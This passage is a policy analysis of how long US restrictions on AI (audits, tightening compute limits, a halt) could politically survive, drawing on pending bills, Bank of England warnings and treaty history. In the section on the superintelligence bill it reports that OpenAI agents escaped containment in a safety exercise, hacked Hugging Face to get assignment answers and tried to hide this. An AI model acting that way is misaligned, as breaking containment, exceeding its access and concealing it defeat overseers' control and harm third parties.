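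Texas may soon provide a harder test. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. The sites under construction there include one of 6,400 megawatts, so a long pause could mean a noticeable loss of building work and tax revenue for Texans. If support for the moratorium survived those losses, it would show that voters can accept a real cost for restricting AI, although their main reason would still be to protect their water and their bills.

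## Three AI policies tested against the evidence

Whether a restriction on AI companies lasted would depend on what it cost and who gained from keeping it. Audits, compute limits and halts differ greatly in both respects.

This section tests specific versions of three policies the United States could adopt. An audit law would make developers of frontier models hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents. A compute limit would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, tighten over time, and rely on chip controls to stop foreign developers from ignoring it. A halt would forbid training models above a set capability until developers passed safety tests.

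| | Audits and incident reports | Tightening compute limit with chip controls | Halt until safety tests are passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and when | A few developers, from the first audit | Chipmakers and the largest developers at once, smaller developers within years | Developers, investors and lenders at once, everyone else later |
| Electoral safety | High | High at first, then falling | Moderate until markets fall, then low |
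| Policy certainty | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Likely defenders | Auditors, state officials, developers that already comply | Security officials and rivals of China, but only for the chip controls | Safety campaigners, some AI researchers |
| Who could reverse it | Congress or a state; lenient auditors could weaken it | Anyone who can block the next cut; a president, for the chip rules | Congress, or a president who controls the testing agency |
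| Chance of lasting at full strength | Fair | Good for chip controls, poor for the limit | Poor without a deal with China |

### Audits and incident reports

If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company on California's $500 million revenue threshold and 0.01% at a company with revenue of $50 billion. Legislators could vote to require such audits with little fear of losing their seats.

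The benefit of audits is less certain. An audit that finds no problems looks the same whether the model was safe or the auditor was careless. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers want. Even a careful auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but can't certify that the model is safe.

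Auditors would have a financial reason to defend the law, but not much money to do it with. Ten developers paying $5 million each would give the profession $50 million a year, less than AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. Auditors would therefore need help from state officials and developers that already comply. Outright repeal still looks unlikely, since Congress has failed several times to override much weaker state laws. The greater risk is that a state keeps the law but never penalises a lenient auditor.

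### A compute limit that tightens

A compute limit that is cut every year would become more burdensome, because each cut would bring smaller developers under it. House elections come every two years, so every second cut would fall in an election year.

Rivalry with China would probably protect the chip controls but not the cap on American developers. Opponents could make the cap useless just by preventing it from being lowered again.

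However well officials enforced it, the limit would also miss some dangerous models, because a limit on future training wouldn't remove models that people have already downloaded. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England warned in November 2026 that malicious actors could disable the safeguards on cheap *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, and then use them.

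A cruder way to limit computation is to stop building data centres. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would ban new ones until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Developers normally gain when Congress does nothing, but under this moratorium they would lose money every month until it acted. That would give them a strong reason to support a safety law, but also to support the weakest one that would end the moratorium.

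### A halt, and what would end it

In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

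The pause would end when a new federal department had rules and a system for reviewing models. Developers would then submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A later president could therefore shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules, or extend it for years by leaving the department unfinished.

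In principle, a halt that ended only when developers passed safety tests would be harder to escape. But the AI Security Institute, in its letter as quoted by Faisal, also found "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. If the tests were applied honestly, the halt might therefore last a decade, and each year of forgone medicines and profits would increase the pressure to lower the pass mark. A government that set a demanding test in 2027 would have to rely on its successors not to weaken it.

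The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people. Some existing models may qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But if a court applied the "precursor" definition to products people already use, their users would come to oppose the law.

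A milder proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have models tested without stopping their training. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, officials would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. Testing would cost developers much less than a halt, but they could still build a dangerous model and use it inside the company.

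### The money that depends on AI

A halt would cost far more than developers' profits. The Bank of England estimates, as Morningstar reports, that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, and a halt would lower those expectations at once.

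The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread to others. Pension funds own shares and bonds issued by many of these companies. A halt would therefore cause losses for voters who never chose to invest in AI, and they could trace those losses to a single law.

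Markets might cope better than this suggests. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value, with little damage elsewhere. But prices partly recovered, and they would have less reason to recover from a fall caused by a law still in force. The Bank suspects that AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, so a halt could also lower them slightly, though homeowners would be unlikely to credit it for cheaper mortgages.

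The Bank expects AI companies to need even more financing in 2027, so a halt gets more expensive the longer a government waits. A promise to halt once models become dangerous is therefore less credible than it sounds. So is the threat to dissolve a company, because few governments would want to bankrupt a firm whose bonds the nation's pension funds hold.

### Fear of losing to China

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep America ahead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

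Their objection is strongest against a long halt. If American developers were a year ahead of Chinese ones, they could stop for six months and still lead. But a halt that lasts until developers pass a test has no fixed length, so nobody could promise voters that the lead would survive. If the main danger is losing control of the systems, however, winning the race would not protect against it, and a halt would at least stop the developers closest to losing control.

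The coalition for a unilateral halt is small. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it is unlikely to pass. Even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, asked for "a more measured approach". A mutual halt might have more powerful supporters. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too.

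### Could an international agreement bind later governments?

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. A later president could ignore this understanding without breaking any law. Written agreements are not much safer if a president can withdraw from them unilaterally. Campos and colleagues note that the elections of 2016 and 2024 both led to American withdrawals from international agreements.

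Summit promises have a poor record too. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 governments and leading AI developers jointly committed to test advanced models before release, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). By the Paris summit of early 2025, "safety" had disappeared from the event's title. Whittlestone recalls in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting he was not there to talk about AI safety.

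The Paris Call of November 2026 has the same weakness. The Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), but none of these governments has direct authority over an American or Chinese training run. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

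The proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain's AI Security Institute will publish draft standards for discussion. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so even a successful compact would restrain a later government only if it led to national laws or a treaty with inspections.

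Such treaties can outlast the governments that sign them. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty stayed in force through five changes of American president and the collapse of the Soviet Union. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

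If the United States and China agreed to a verified halt on AI training, fear of China could become a reason to keep it. An American president who resumed training would free China to do the same, so even a president who cared only about the race with China might prefer to stay in the deal. This works only if each side can detect cheating. Secret training runs are much harder to find than missiles are to count, and they get harder to find as training needs fewer chips every year.

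A crisis might quickly make such a deal possible. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, therefore recommends drafting treaties and agreeing on unacceptable risks in advance. Germany changed its nuclear policy within days of the Fukushima accident, so having a draft ready could matter a great deal. But support that comes from shock can fade, and the treaty would still need inspections and a penalty for leaving.

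### Costs now and no visible benefit

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), the policy researcher Anton Leicht makes the fullest pessimistic case. He argues that rules for technology that does not yet exist "frontload costs and delay benefits". To win support anyway, campaigners describe frightening scenarios, and politicians stop listening if these don't come true soon. He thinks this has already happened with warnings about AI-designed pathogens.

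Leicht's later essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* adds that people support safety rules in polls but rank them far below other concerns. Parties can quietly pass a rule together if it imposes little burden, but a burdensome rule tempts one side to attack it. Events may not help either, because AI "could go well up until it goes really badly".

The best argument that democracies can sustain these policies is that the costs fall on a few unpopular companies. If voters never feel a cost, the lack of a visible benefit does not matter much. The record of state laws and the 2026 votes support this argument in the case of audits. The argument also works for a compute limit, as long as only the largest developers have to obey the limit. It fails for a halt, because savers would lose money along with the companies.

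Leicht was too pessimistic about warning signs, at least so far. The break-ins of 2026 were serious but far from catastrophic, and Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when announcing the bill. But Leicht's point about priorities still holds, because most successful candidates who attacked the industry talked about data centres and power bills.

### Design features that could make a rule last

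An **independent agency** takes decisions away from legislators who face an election and gives officials time to become expert. Leicht considers the AI safety institutes the main success of early AI policy, because they gained expertise without provoking much opposition. Both the American and the British institute survived a change of government. But neither can stop a company from doing anything, and an agency with that power would face much more opposition. Legal independence may not protect such an agency. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded through the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't cut off its money, yet in February 2025 its new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work. Copying an agency's legal form is not enough either. Campos and colleagues describe how Ireland and Finland imitated Britain's climate law but had different capacity to monitor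 and enforce it, and the attempts failed.

An **automatic trigger** tightens the rule unless somebody stops it. Suppose each side has an even chance of getting a law past each of three veto points. If supporters need a new law for every cut in a compute limit, they will get three cuts in a row only 0.2% of the time. If the cuts happen automatically and opponents need a law to stop each one, all three will go through 67% of the time.

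Swedish pensions are good evidence that an automatic trigger can work. A formula cut them in 2010 and 2014, both election years, although parliament softened the first cut. The main parties had designed the system together, so none of them could easily campaign against it. In the United States, a 1997 law was supposed to cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress allowed one cut, in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times and abolished it in 2015. With a trigger, a policy's opponents have to act to stop it, but a group that both parties want to please can still get its way every time. AI developers are more likely to become such a group if the economy depends on them.

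With **scheduled reviews**, a government can correct a rule without reopening the argument about whether to have one. The ozone treaty has the best record of using them. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers if two-thirds vote to do so, which binds all members. A review becomes dangerous when the rule expires unless legislators renew it. The American ban on many semi-automatic rifles, passed in 1994, lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A review of an AI rule should therefore leave the old rule in force until a new one replaces it.

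**Gradual costs** give people time to adjust and keep any single increase from becoming a crisis. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne and has since more than quadrupled it. A 1983 law is still raising the American retirement age to 67. But a slow schedule can also give opponents a chance to block each increase, as Congress did with payroll taxes in the 1940s. For AI, the bigger problem is that a rule phased in over ten years may not take full effect until after the danger has arrived.

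**Compensation** can turn opponents into supporters, as it apparently did in Spain's coal towns. Campos and colleagues also cite survey evidence that American fossil-fuel communities support climate policy if they believe the promised local investment will come. But governments may also have to accept delays, as when Polish mining unions negotiated closure dates as late as 2049. A government could afford to help construction workers or towns that lost a data centre, but compensating investors would cost far more. A tenth of the cloud companies' $4 trillion in debts and commitments would be about eight times what Germany promised its coal regions and lignite companies.

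**Firms with a stake in a rule** have a reason to defend it even when the public isn't paying attention. After the accounting fraud at Enron, a 2002 law made listed companies pay auditors to check their financial controls. Companies complained about the cost and Congress exempted smaller ones, but large companies still had to comply more than two decades later. However, auditors are paid whether or not they find problems, and Enron's own auditor had approved its accounts, so the law also created a public board to inspect auditors. Illinois gave no state body a comparable role in its AI audits. Adding one would probably improve safety more than making the law harder to repeal.

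### Locking in a mistake

A durable rule can be a bad one. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, however small the dose. Chemists later learned to detect traces far too small to matter, and the rule began to threaten useful pesticides. Congress did not exempt them until 1996, and the rule still applies to other additives. In 2025, it led the Food and Drug Administration to ban a red dye that causes cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans.

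AI rules could become outdated much faster. A safety test written for chatbots might be of little use for systems that run companies. A mistaken audit rule wastes a few million dollars a year, so legislators can reasonably make it hard to repeal. A mistaken halt could lead to many deaths if it delayed medicines, so its supporters should accept evidence-based conditions for ending it. They could make the duty to pass a test hard to repeal while letting an expert body revise the test. The expert body would then be the obvious target for lobbying, but it would at least have to defend each change in public.

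### Capture by large developers

Large developers may also support rules that mainly hurt their competitors. Relative to revenue, the $5 million audit costs the company at the threshold a hundred times as much as the one with $50 billion. Large developers could also lend regulators their experts, help write the standards and later hire the officials. Leicht notes that critics have already dismissed testing requirements as regulatory capture because the requirements matched what leading developers wanted.

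A rule that industry supports can still be good. DuPont profited from the ban on CFCs, which helped the ban last, and the ban still protected the ozone layer. A rule should be judged by whether it makes its corporate supporters stop doing something dangerous. The ban made DuPont stop producing CFCs, but an AI developer that supports audits gives up very little if it writes the standard, picks the auditor and passes every year. Exempting small companies would reduce the harm to competition, but it wouldn't make an easy audit harder to pass. To do that, a public body has to set the standard, and it needs enough expertise to notice when the largest companies are asking for something that suits only them.
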